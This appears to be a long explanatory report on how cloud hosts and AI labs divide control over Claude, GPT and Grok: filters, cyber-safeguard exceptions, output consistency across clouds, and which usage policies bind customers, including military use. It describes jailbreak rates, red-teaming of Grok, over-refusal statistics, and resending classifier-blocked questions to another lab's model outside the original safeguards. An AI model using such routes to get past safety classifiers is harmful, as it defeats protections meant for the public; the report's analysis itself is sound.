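Amazon leaves this kind of filter to the customer. Its tool, Bedrock Guardrails, has adjustable filters for categories such as hate, sexual content and violence, and it can also block topics that the customer describes. The tool does nothing until the customer creates a guardrail and applies it. The customer can later loosen or remove the guardrail without Amazon's approval, so Bedrock has no equivalent of Microsoft's application form for managed customers.

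Removing a guardrail does not remove the model's built-in safeguards or Amazon's own abuse detection. AWS recommends that customers who run into these first check the lab's usage policy, then test several models on realistic examples and count how often each one refuses. A police analyst using Azure would ask the cloud host to switch off a filter, while one using Bedrock would ask the lab for an exception or choose another lab's model.

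Google's arrangement for Gemini is simpler because Google is both the lab and the cloud host, so its decisions about filters take no authority away from an outside lab. As of 2025, customers could set thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, or turn these filters off. They could not change other protections, such as those against child sexual abuse material. The Gemini settings do not apply to Claude on Vertex AI, which has its own safeguards.

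### Exceptions that Anthropic grants

Anthropic's main exception scheme concerns cybersecurity, where the same skills serve attackers and defenders. A request to write a working exploit might come from a criminal or from a company testing its own network. Anthropic's classifiers block many such requests. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as of October, offers verified professionals three levels of looser safeguards on its Mythos models and recent Opus and Sonnet models:

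- Defense Access covers malware analysis, incident response and checking whether a vulnerability is real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's systems and the development of tools for them. It is for organisations only, with up to 75 users. Applicants need evidence of their work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report.
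- Specialized Access covers testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

None of these turns the safeguards off completely. Anthropic forbids some activities at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. It warns that approved users may still have requests refused or blocked. It can restrict or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. By default, participants must let it retain their data.

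Anthropic gives more weight to the applicant's work than Microsoft does with its "managed customer" test, and it doesn't require an account team. An independent researcher with an identity document can qualify for Defense Access. However, Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass on the capabilities or use them for other purposes.

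Anthropic makes these decisions even for customers who buy Claude through a cloud company. At first it could not offer the program everywhere. According to an earlier 2026 version of its guide, Anthropic accepted applications from customers of Microsoft Foundry but not of Bedrock or Vertex AI. Of the three, Foundry was the only one where Anthropic ran the inference itself. As late as August, Google Cloud said it did not support the program.

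By October that statement was out of date. Anthropic now lists all three levels for the Google-managed service. The customer links a Google Cloud project to Anthropic's verification portal, turns on the approved level there, accepts Google's safety addendum and tells Google to share data with Anthropic. Whoever runs the undocumented filters that Google describes as "shipped" with Claude, the service can apply different safeguards to different customers on Google's machines, and Anthropic decides which customers qualify.

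Bedrock is further behind because it does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, according to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic requires that review by default. For now, Bedrock customers can join the program only if they already have an exemption from the data retention rules for Fable 5.1. Anthropic plans to open the program to others on Bedrock through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a forthcoming arrangement under which eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

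Anthropic has kept the power to grant exceptions on machines it does not operate, but it has had to wait for the cloud hosts. During the delay, customers on Bedrock and Vertex AI could not get the looser safeguards already available to customers on Foundry.

OpenAI has a comparable scheme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber, but Microsoft's rules for modifying Azure's filter do not mention it. A security firm vetted by OpenAI therefore cannot assume that Microsoft will loosen the filter on Azure, and Microsoft's approval does not make a firm a member of OpenAI's scheme.

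### When the cloud host is stricter than the lab

Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is an example of a cloud host adding restrictions to a lab's model. Microsoft began offering Grok 3 on Azure on 19 May 2025. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *xAI's Grok 3 Comes To Microsoft Azure*, the Azure versions were "decidedly more locked down" than the ones on X, Musk's social network. However, Microsoft's launch post, *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (Sambasivam, 2025), described content filtering as optional and said customers could turn the safety settings up or down.

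Microsoft became more careful that summer. In July the Grok chatbot posted pro-Hitler messages on X, days before xAI released Grok 4. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Microsoft spent the month red-teaming the new model, which involves trying to provoke harmful behaviour. One source called some of the early results "very ugly". Microsoft prepared a private preview for selected customers instead of opening the model to everyone on Azure.

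Grok 4 reached Azure's general catalogue in September. Microsoft said that it had worked closely with xAI on safety over the previous month and that Azure's content filter was on by default. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *Grok 4* (2025), described the model as "less aligned" than others Microsoft had evaluated and sold directly. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on tests of resistance to jailbreaks. Microsoft advised customers to use both the content filter and a safety message in the system prompt.

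Microsoft went beyond advice with the next model, Grok 4.1, by adding a safety prompt "that cannot be disabled", as Moneypenny (2026) announced in February in *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*. Microsoft can therefore change how Grok behaves on Azure without retraining it.

A prompt works only to the extent that the model follows it. Microsoft's *grok-4-20-reasoning* describes a later version, Grok 4.20, as less safe than the other models Microsoft had evaluated and sold directly, with a significantly higher rate of successful jailbreaks. A user who can get the model to ignore its training may be able to get it to ignore Microsoft's prompt too. This is a good reason to add a filter outside the model. Microsoft requires customers to use both a prompt and a filter with Grok 4.20, but warns that the two together will probably not address all the risks.

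Microsoft does not explain how this requirement fits with its approval process, which covers every model it sells directly, including Grok. A managed customer could in principle apply to have the filter turned off, but the entry for Grok 4.20 mentions no exception.

Nothing in these announcements suggests that xAI objected, and the two companies prepared the Grok 4 launch together. Microsoft's restrictions apply only to Grok on Azure, so a customer who finds them too strict can buy access directly from xAI.

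## Does the same model behave differently on different clouds?

Grok behaves differently on Azure partly because Microsoft adds its own safety prompt and filter. Even without such additions, a customer can get different answers from the same model on two clouds. A host cannot change the model's trained knowledge, tone or refusals without training it further, but it chooses the chips and serving software, and often the retirement dates. It can also add its own text before the customer's, and its service may lack features that the lab offers directly.

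### Chips and serving software

A model produces each token by adding and multiplying many rounded numbers. Because of the rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. The effect is usually too small to notice. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

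In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) measured the effect on a server the author controlled. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with public weights, judged whether documents about blood glucose meters satisfied sentences from US regulatory guidance. It answered "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine" and quoted its evidence. Suzuki sent 70 prompts five times each, with eight programs sending requests at once. When the serving software made results independent of the batch, all 350 outputs matched earlier runs exactly. With that setting off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the verdict varied on 5.

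The chip also made a difference. When Suzuki ran the same model weights and software on a different Nvidia processor, the verdict changed on 30 of 650 assessments with identical prompts, or nearly 5%.

A host can also save money by storing the weights less precisely (quantization). *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that offer gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights. The six that used a lower-precision format scored 5.5 points below the full-precision reference on one set of mathematics problems and 9 points below on a harder set. Anyone may host that model, but a lab that licenses a closed model can set conditions. Anthropic told its users in 2025 that it had "strict equivalence standards" for running Claude on Amazon's, Nvidia's and Google's chips, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

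### The lab's own service compared with the cloud

Suzuki also tested seven closed models in October 2026, each through both the developer's own service and a cloud platform. Suzuki sent the same 70 prompts five times a day on two consecutive days. The table gives the number of prompts on which the first day's five runs disagreed with one another. In each pair, the first number is for the developer's service and the second is for the cloud platform.

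| Model | Cloud platform | Verdict varied | Cited passage varied | Any difference in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Bedrock | 4 / 0 | 11 / 1 | 31 / 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Bedrock | 13 / 14 | 42 / 42 | 70 / 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Bedrock | 11 / 10 | 23 / 28 | 70 / 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Azure | 6 / 10 | 11 / 15 | 70 / 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Azure | 14 / 18 | 20 / 25 | 70 / 70 |
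| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Vertex AI | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 52 / 61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Vertex AI | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 11 |

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a clear difference, and its results varied less from run to run on Bedrock than on Anthropic's own service. The gap in verdicts could be chance (p = 0.125), but the gaps in cited passages and in output are too large to be chance. Suzuki could not inspect either service, so the cause is unknown. Haiku 4.5 was also the only model that ran without reasoning and with a setting that should make it always choose the most likely token. The other models varied more from run to run, which could hide a small difference between platforms.

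The route comparison measures how often each service's own answers varied, so it would miss a case where Azure's copy of a model tended to answer "Satisfied" and OpenAI's "Not satisfied", but both varied equally often. Suzuki did not test accuracy, and works for a company that sells an alternative designed to give identical results every time. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that a cloud customer gets a noticeably less stable model.

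Testing on a single day can mislead a buyer. On both Google's developer service and Vertex AI, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in all five runs each day, but overnight one verdict changed on one service and two changed on the other, under the same model name. Results may also differ within one cloud. Mujtaba's problem with refused appointment bookings reportedly ended with the move to another Azure region. A commenter on the forum guessed that Microsoft might have been updating its safety systems region by region, but nobody confirmed it.

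### Detecting an altered model

A customer who suspects that a host has altered a model can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to both services, about ten times each, and counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. The test then calculates:

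difference = similarity within the trusted copy's answers + similarity within the host's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

If both services run the same model in the same way, the result should be close to zero. Repeating the calculation on samples that all come from the trusted copy shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.

In summer 2024 this test flagged 11 of 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models. Bedrock failed at least one test on three of its four models, while Azure passed them all. These results are more than two years old and are weak evidence about either cloud today, but they show that well-known hosts could run the same public weights and produce measurably different text.

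A failed test does not prove that the host changed the weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) traced one apparent mismatch to a service that left off the space at the start of each answer. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), differences in serving software alone misled the test. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to models whose identity they knew, and the 2024 test wrongly rejected 67% of them. Their own test, based on which of several equivalent tools a model picks, such as Gmail or Outlook for sending an email, was wrong 7% of the time. But a customer may care about added system prompts as much as changed weights, because both can change the answers.

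The token count on a bill can show that text the customer never sees was added to a message. In *Forty Questions* (2026), Parikh asked models for the date through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. The question was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. The number of extra tokens was the same for every message, so someone was adding a fixed block of text, though Parikh could not tell whether it was xAI or OpenRouter. Parikh also identified models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". Of 96 services offering public-weight models on OpenRouter, 92 matched the model they advertised. One advertised as Llama 4 Maverick was running Gemma 4.

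Parikh did not audit the three big clouds. Outsiders have no copy of the weights of a closed model like Claude to test against, so they can at best compare a cloud's service with the lab's own, which adds its own text and filters.

Such a comparison would be especially useful for refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, and Claude models were much more likely to refuse than others. The paper attributes this mainly to the service used to access Claude, and less to its weights, because nearly all of Claude's refusals fell into the same category. That is weak evidence, since training can also produce uniform refusals. If this explanation is right, though, a host that ran Anthropic's filters differently could change how often Claude refuses. A better test would send the same prompts to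 one Claude model through both Anthropic and Bedrock, which the study's main comparison did not do.

### Anthropic's faults in 2025

Buying directly from the lab does not guarantee the most faithful version of its model. In August and early September 2025, three faults made Claude's answers worse, mostly for people using Anthropic's own service. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, gives Anthropic's account of them:

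- From 5 August, Anthropic's routing system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. A change in how it spread the load made this worse on 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The peak on Bedrock was 0.18%, and on Vertex AI the share stayed below 0.0004%.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Cloud platforms were unaffected.
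- On the same day, an update exposed a bug in the compiler, the software that prepares the model's program for those chips. The bug could make the likeliest next token drop out of consideration. This did not affect the cloud platforms either.

The largest share of requests that the routing fault affected on Bedrock was about a ninetieth of the largest share overall. But the fault still reached Bedrock, which suggests Bedrock then shared some software or settings with Anthropic's own service. If so, a host that receives a lab's updates can receive its mistakes too.

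Anthropic had trouble finding the faults even on its own machines. Its evaluations did not detect the problems users were noticing, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the faulty conversations, according to the extracts in Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*. Those engineers have no access to Bedrock's servers today, so they would depend on AWS and its customers to track down a similar fault there.

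The product built around a model can also make its answers worse. Anthropic traced six weeks of complaints about Claude Code, its programming assistant, to three product changes in March and April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that the changes did not affect the model's weights or the service that developers call directly.

### Missing features and blocked requests

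Claude in Foundry follows the retirement schedule of Anthropic's own service, unlike the Google-managed version. Features differ even within Foundry. When Anthropic runs Claude on Azure's infrastructure, the model can't execute code and has only basic versions of web search. It has to add up a spreadsheet in text, while a model with the same weights on Anthropic's own infrastructure can run a program to do it.

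Foundry also lacks server-side fallback, a setting that lets Anthropic's service automatically pass a request to another model. Anthropic tells Foundry customers to program the switch themselves. Suppose a biologist uses a research tool to ask Fable 5.2 about a toxin, and a safety classifier blocks the question. With server-side fallback, the tool could receive an answer from a second Claude model. On Foundry, the biologist gets a refusal unless the tool's developer has already deployed a second model and written code that recognises the block and resends the question. The same question can therefore get an answer on one platform and a refusal on the other, even if the classifier is equally strict on both.

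The developer's code can fail in less obvious ways. Fable 5.2 runs only on Anthropic's infrastructure, where it can execute code. If the developer adds Opus 5.5 as the backup with Foundry's default settings, it will run on Azure's infrastructure, where any request that needs code execution will return an error. Haiku 4.5 would be a risky backup for long documents because it accepts only 200,000 tokens at a time, compared with Fable's million. The developer could instead send blocked questions to another lab's model in the Azure catalogue, but Anthropic's safeguards would not apply to that model. Customers who buy directly from Anthropic can do this too, but on Foundry everyone who wants a fallback has to write the code and choose where blocked questions go.

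### Fine-tuning through a host

Customers can change the weights of some models through fine-tuning, which is further training on their own examples. An insurer might use old claim summaries to teach a model its house style. The effects can spread beyond the intended task. For the 2024 test, Gao and two colleagues trained a small Llama model on computer code, and after only 42 training steps they could usually detect a change in how it continued Wikipedia paragraphs. Fine-tuning can also unintentionally make a model less likely to refuse requests it was trained to refuse, so it matters who checks the result.

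On Azure, Microsoft decides whether a fine-tuned version of an OpenAI model is safe enough to use, unless a private agreement gives OpenAI some say. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for fine-tuning these models described two automatic checks. Microsoft first screened the training data and stopped the job if it found too much harmful content. After training, it ran simulated conversations with the new model and blocked deployment if too many of the answers were harmful. Customers could not adjust these thresholds, even if they had permission to turn off the ordinary content filter. OpenAI received neither the training data nor the finished model.

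Amazon began offering fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, in 2024. Anthropic said at the time that its fine-tuning method preserved the model's low rate of harmful answers, and that customers' training data stayed within AWS. Because Anthropic cannot access AWS's machines, only AWS or the customer can check that customer's data or fine-tuned model.

### The host's rank in the model's instructions

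Labs also train their models to give some people's instructions more weight than others'. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude distinguishes between Anthropic, "operators" who build products with Claude, and users. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a reasonably trusted manager, within limits that Anthropic sets. A cloud host gets no special weight for hosting the model, because weight depends on a party's role in the conversation. If Amazon builds a shopping assistant on Claude and writes the system prompt, it is an operator like any other company that does so.

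If a host added text to a customer's system prompt, Claude would probably give the added text an operator's authority too, because it would have no reliable way to tell who wrote which part. The host would gain little by signing the text "Anthropic", since the constitution tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims to speak for the company. The constitution also tells Claude to withdraw its help if it has strong evidence that its proper chain of command has been compromised, for example because someone has stolen its weights. A licensed host has not stolen the weights, but if it later broke its agreement with Anthropic, Claude would have to discover that from the text it received.

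OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The December 2025 version ranks OpenAI's fixed "root" rules first, then system messages, developers, users and, last, adjustable guidelines. A customer building on Azure is a developer, and Microsoft, as the host, has no level of its own. OpenAI reserves the system level for itself. But the model recognises a system message by a label in the text it receives, and the software that runs inference attaches the labels. Microsoft controls that software on Azure, so it could technically rank its own text above the customer's, though its contract with OpenAI may forbid this. OpenAI's root rules should still hold, because OpenAI trains its models to put them above any system message.

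## Whose usage policy binds the customer?

A lab can train a model to refuse certain requests, but the model has only the text it receives. A request to translate a recorded phone call usually doesn't show whether the translation is for a court or for an officer choosing a target. Usage policies partly address this by restricting what customers may use the model for. These policies work through contracts, which ordinarily bind only those who agreed to them, so a lab's policy applies to a cloud customer only if the customer's own agreement includes it.

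Customers who use Claude or Grok through a cloud provider are bound by the developer's usage policy. OpenAI's models on Azure are an important exception. Customers there agree to Microsoft's rules, and OpenAI's usage policy does not apply. This is how the US Department of Defense was reportedly able to try OpenAI's models in 2023, when OpenAI's policy still banned military use.

### Microsoft's rules for OpenAI's models

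A company that uses GPT-6 Astra on Azure has its contract with Microsoft. Microsoft licenses the models it sells directly as part of the customer's Foundry agreement, and adds special terms for models from some labs, including xAI, Meta and Mistral. It has none for OpenAI's models, so only Microsoft's general rules apply to them.

Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services has the most detailed of these rules. The April 2025 version lists 21 restrictions on use, none of which mentions armed forces or war. The closest is a ban on using the services "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". Microsoft evidently interprets this ban narrowly. Read literally, it would rule out much of what an army does, yet Microsoft was advertising Azure OpenAI to the US military in the same month.

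The code is more specific about police. State and local police departments in the United States may not use the services for facial recognition, and no police force anywhere may use them to identify passers-by in real time through officers' body cameras. The code has no equivalent rule for soldiers, but military customers must follow its general rules, which require human oversight of any decision that might physically harm someone and forbid persistent tracking of individuals without their consent.

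Some of the content rules are also too broad to apply literally. Microsoft prohibits content that "describes" self-injury, which would cover the psychiatrist's notes in Müller's case, and content that depicts an act of terrorism, which would cover a news report. Customers have to obey these rules whatever their filter settings, even if they have permission to turn the filter off. That permission can relax one restriction on use, by allowing a customer to identify people by their faces or voices.

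Because these rules are so broad, their effect depends heavily on how Microsoft interprets them. Microsoft may, at its "sole discretion", cut off customers it judges to have broken the code, and it can revise the code at any time. Its published terms give OpenAI no part in either decision.

### How xAI and Meta keep a say on Azure

Normally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. If an Azure customer broke a promise to Microsoft not to misuse Grok, xAI would be an outsider with no right to sue. The law in the United States and many other countries makes an exception for third-party beneficiaries, who are outsiders the parties meant the contract to benefit.

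Microsoft uses this exception for Grok. Its terms bind customers to xAI's acceptable use policy and name xAI as "an intended third-party beneficiary with the right to enforce" it. If a customer broke the policy and Microsoft did nothing, xAI could still sue the customer.

This right is limited in practice. xAI first has to find out about the breach, and Microsoft runs the service. A lawsuit is also slow, and the clause gives xAI no way to cut off the customer in the meantime. The customer still has to obey both companies' rules. Microsoft's code bans erotic and romantic chatbots, for example, so a customer could not build one with Grok on Azure even if xAI's policy allowed it.

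Meta has the same right to enforce its terms when Microsoft sells Llama 3 and Llama 4 directly. Those terms forbid uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". An army would therefore be forbidden to use Llama to help draft orders, but could use GPT, which Microsoft also sells in the Azure catalogue.

Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, has even stricter terms. The customer must immediately cut off any end user whom the lab reasonably suspects of breaking the rules. If the customer breaks any of the terms, its licence ends automatically.

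Microsoft is thus willing to write another company's rules, including a ban on military use, into its own contracts. It could in principle have done the same with OpenAI's old ban.

### Claude's terms on Bedrock and Vertex AI

Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock, although AWS runs the model. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, as of June 2026, customers accept a version of Anthropic's commercial terms written for Bedrock. They may use Claude only in compliance with those terms, which include Anthropic's usage policy and its list of supported countries. AWS's service terms also apply.

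The contract gives Anthropic some of the control over Bedrock customers that it lacks technically. Customers must cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information, including about who they are and how they use Claude. Anthropic may suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the usage policy, and it may end the agreement without giving a reason on 30 days' notice. Disputes between Anthropic and the customer go to arbitration, in Dublin for most European customers and in San Francisco for everyone else.

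The terms do not explain how a suspension would work. AWS checks every caller on Bedrock, so Anthropic would presumably have to ask AWS to block the customer. A customer who ignored Anthropic's questions would breach the contract but could keep using the model until AWS blocked them.

As of August 2026, Google Cloud also states that Anthropic's commercial terms govern the use of Claude on Vertex AI, unless the customer has another agreement with Anthropic. An extra section of those terms covers Fable and Mythos models. For these models, someone with authority to bind the organisation must also accept Google's own safety addendum once for each project.

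Google also helps enforce Anthropic's terms. It uses its abuse monitoring to check that customers comply, and its employees may contact a customer about a suspicious prompt. If the abuse is severe or the customer doesn't fix the problem, Google may suspend access to the AI platform or to other Google Cloud services. A company that broke Anthropic's policy could therefore also lose access to databases and websites it hosts with Google.

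Anthropic's terms presumably apply to Claude in Microsoft Foundry too, since Anthropic is the seller there. A use allowed under Microsoft's rules for GPT may therefore breach those terms if the customer runs it on Claude in the same Azure account.

The differences are just as large among the smaller suppliers on Bedrock. Stability AI, an image-model company, forbids using its models for law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes. AWS itself supplies Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi, under the licences that the Chinese labs published with the weights. A police force comparing models on Bedrock has to read a separate contract for almost every lab.

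### OpenAI's models on Bedrock

OpenAI's main models were not available on Bedrock until spring 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) reported on 28 April that GPT-5.4 was available there in preview. OpenAI and Microsoft had announced a revised partnership the day before.

OpenAI's own terms apply to the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock. AWS's marketplace listings, *OpenAI GPT-5.5 (Amazon Bedrock Edition)* and *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*, name OpenAI as the seller and require customers to accept its licence agreement. Dickens's launch post, *Get started with OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna on Amazon Bedrock*, which OpenAI and AWS wrote together, describes the GPT-5.6 models as "subject to the OpenAI terms".

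One AWS document conflicts with the listings and the launch post. AWS refers GPT-5.6 Terra customers to its general list of third-party terms, which in June named AWS as the seller of OpenAI's models on Bedrock. But that list covered only the public-weight gpt-oss models and predated GPT-5.6, which reached Bedrock on 13 July. The listings and the launch post are therefore better evidence for the newer models.

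OpenAI's usage policies are very probably part of the Bedrock agreement. OpenAI already included them in its contracts with business customers in 2023, and it would be odd to leave them out when selling under its own name.

If so, the rules for using a lab's models depend on which cloud hosts them. Assuming OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock in the same way as GPT-5.6, a customer whose project breaks OpenAI's policy could move the project to Azure and would then have to follow only Microsoft's policy. The model would have the same weights and trained refusals on both clouds.

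US government agencies now have this choice too. In August 2026, AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced the two models for GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud regions for US government work. However, large agencies often negotiate their own contracts, so the terms they sign may differ from the published ones.

| Model and platform | Seller | Usage rules | Who may enforce them against the customer |
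|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft's | Microsoft |
| Grok on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft's and xAI's | Microsoft; xAI for its own policy |
| Llama 3 and 4 on Azure, sold directly | Microsoft | Microsoft's and Meta's | Microsoft; Meta for its own terms |
| Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic | Anthropic's and AWS's | Anthropic and AWS, each for its own terms |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on Bedrock | OpenAI | OpenAI's and AWS's | OpenAI and AWS, each for its own terms |
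| Claude on Vertex AI, Google managed | Google bills; the usage terms are Anthropic's | Anthropic's and Google's | Anthropic; Google, which also monitors compliance with Anthropic's terms |

### The Pentagon's early use of Azure OpenAI

OpenAI's usage policy used to ban "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" on 10 January 2024.

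In March 2026, WIRED reported that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft as early as 2023, while OpenAI's ban on military use was still in place. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, called the arrangement an apparent workaround. Spokespeople for OpenAI and Microsoft told WIRED that Azure OpenAI had never been subject to OpenAI's policies.

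WIRED's account of the experiments relies on unnamed sources, but the wording of the ban is documented, and both companies have confirmed on the record that it did not cover Azure. That exclusion matters most for the lab's authority, because it means OpenAI's policy would not have stopped the Pentagon from running tests through Azure in 2023, whether or not it did.

Documents from around that time support the companies' account. The August version of OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) was an agreement "between OpenAI, L.L.C. and you" that incorporated the usage policies and covered OpenAI's own services, such as its API and ChatGPT Enterprise. A Pentagon office that bought access from Microsoft would not have been a party to it. Microsoft's separate *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, a forerunner of the 2025 code, required customers to register and to keep meaningful human oversight.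 It applied alongside Microsoft's acceptable use policy.

The Pentagon's later access to Azure OpenAI is public. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) gives the dates:

- In September 2024, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which approves cloud services for the Pentagon, cleared Azure OpenAI for Impact Levels 4 and 5. These cover sensitive but unclassified work.
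- In early 2025, the service received authorisation for Microsoft's Top Secret government cloud.
- In February 2025, the defence agency cleared it for Impact Level 6, which covers information classified as secret.

All of this happened after OpenAI dropped the ban. It does not contradict WIRED's sources, because an office can test software on harmless data long before anyone clears it for secrets.

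The same announcement mentions a project in which Microsoft and the company Scale AI would help American commanders in the Pacific and Europe draft operations plans and orders. It doesn't specify whether the project uses OpenAI's models, but Microsoft evidently reads its own ban on harm as allowing the planning of military operations.

### What OpenAI changed in January 2024

OpenAI replaced its ban on "military and warfare" uses with a rule against using its service "to harm yourself or others". The new rule still gave developing or using weapons as an example of a forbidden use. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported the change within days. OpenAI had not announced it, and described the rewritten policy as clearer and more readable.

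OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix later added that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, citing a plan to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, told The Intercept that OpenAI's new policy put more weight on legality and less on safety. Khlaaf pointed out that developing weapons and fighting wars can be lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the new wording allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as it avoided weapons, narrowly defined.

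The criticism was fair with respect to OpenAI's own customers. The change made no contractual difference to Azure customers, because Microsoft's terms applied to them before and after it. In 2023, Microsoft's code of conduct was a better guide than OpenAI's policy to whether armies could use OpenAI's models.

### Did the Pentagon get round OpenAI's rule?

The case for calling it evasion starts with how OpenAI described its rules. In January 2024, Felix told The Intercept that OpenAI disallowed "any use of our technology, including by the military," to develop weapons or injure people. That is hard to reconcile with the later statement that OpenAI's policies never applied to Azure, where customers were using the same technology. Anyone who read the policy in 2023 would reasonably have concluded that armies could not use OpenAI's models, but if WIRED's sources are right, the Pentagon could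 use them through Azure.

OpenAI also seemed reluctant to defend the ban. The Intercept reported that as early as 2023 the company was unwilling to say whether it would enforce the rule against the Pentagon. OpenAI may have known that its policy had a large gap, or it may not have decided what to do.

Alternatively, OpenAI may have knowingly licensed this authority away. It allowed Microsoft, already a major defence contractor, to sell its models under Microsoft's terms. It is hard to believe that nobody at OpenAI foresaw military customers. Two years before WIRED's story, when The Intercept asked for comment on the policy change, Suchman and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute both brought up the partnership with Microsoft without any leak to prompt them.

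Meta's terms show that a lab's ban on military use can still apply on Azure. The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect, because Meta releases Llama's weights publicly under a licence that already contains restrictions, while OpenAI negotiated privately with Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in it. Still, OpenAI's ban could have applied on Azure only if the two companies had agreed to this, and by their own account they had not.

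The contracts support this second explanation. A customer can't break a rule that was never part of its agreement, and both companies' statements fit the documents from the period. How deliberate OpenAI's choice was remains unproved. It must have known that Microsoft had its own terms, but the contracts don't show whether its leaders thought about military use when they granted the licence, or heard about the Pentagon's experiments at the time.

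The charge of evasion is still fair where the public is concerned, because OpenAI published what looked like a limit on its technology but applied only to its direct customers. OpenAI has since begun to deal with the Pentagon directly, under the contract it announced in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

The same gap appeared in the Israeli military's wartime use of commercial AI, the subject of an Associated Press investigation that Fortune (2025) carried in February 2025. The military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose steeply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It used AI to search intelligence, intercepted communications and surveillance for suspicious speech and behaviour, and to learn its enemies' movements.

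The Israeli military obtained OpenAI's models through Azure. Common Dreams reported that OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military. Both can be true, because an Azure OpenAI customer has a contract with Microsoft and not with OpenAI. OpenAI's statement was accurate, but readers could learn very little from it about whether the military was using the models.

OpenAI's policy still banned military use for the first three months of the war. If the Israeli military was already using the models then, it was in the same position as the Pentagon, because OpenAI's published policy forbade the use but neither customer had ever agreed to that policy.

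Microsoft at first defended its conduct. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported in May that the company had acknowledged selling advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war and helping efforts to find and rescue hostages. Microsoft said it had so far found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza.

In August 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened another review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, and that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

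Microsoft had therefore enforced its own rules against a state customer during a war. This is some evidence that a cloud host will sometimes put its policy ahead of a large government contract. Microsoft's terms leave this kind of decision to Microsoft alone. The announcement referred to AI services in general, so it is unclear whether the disabled services included OpenAI's models. If they did, Microsoft decided under its own rules how an army could use OpenAI's models.

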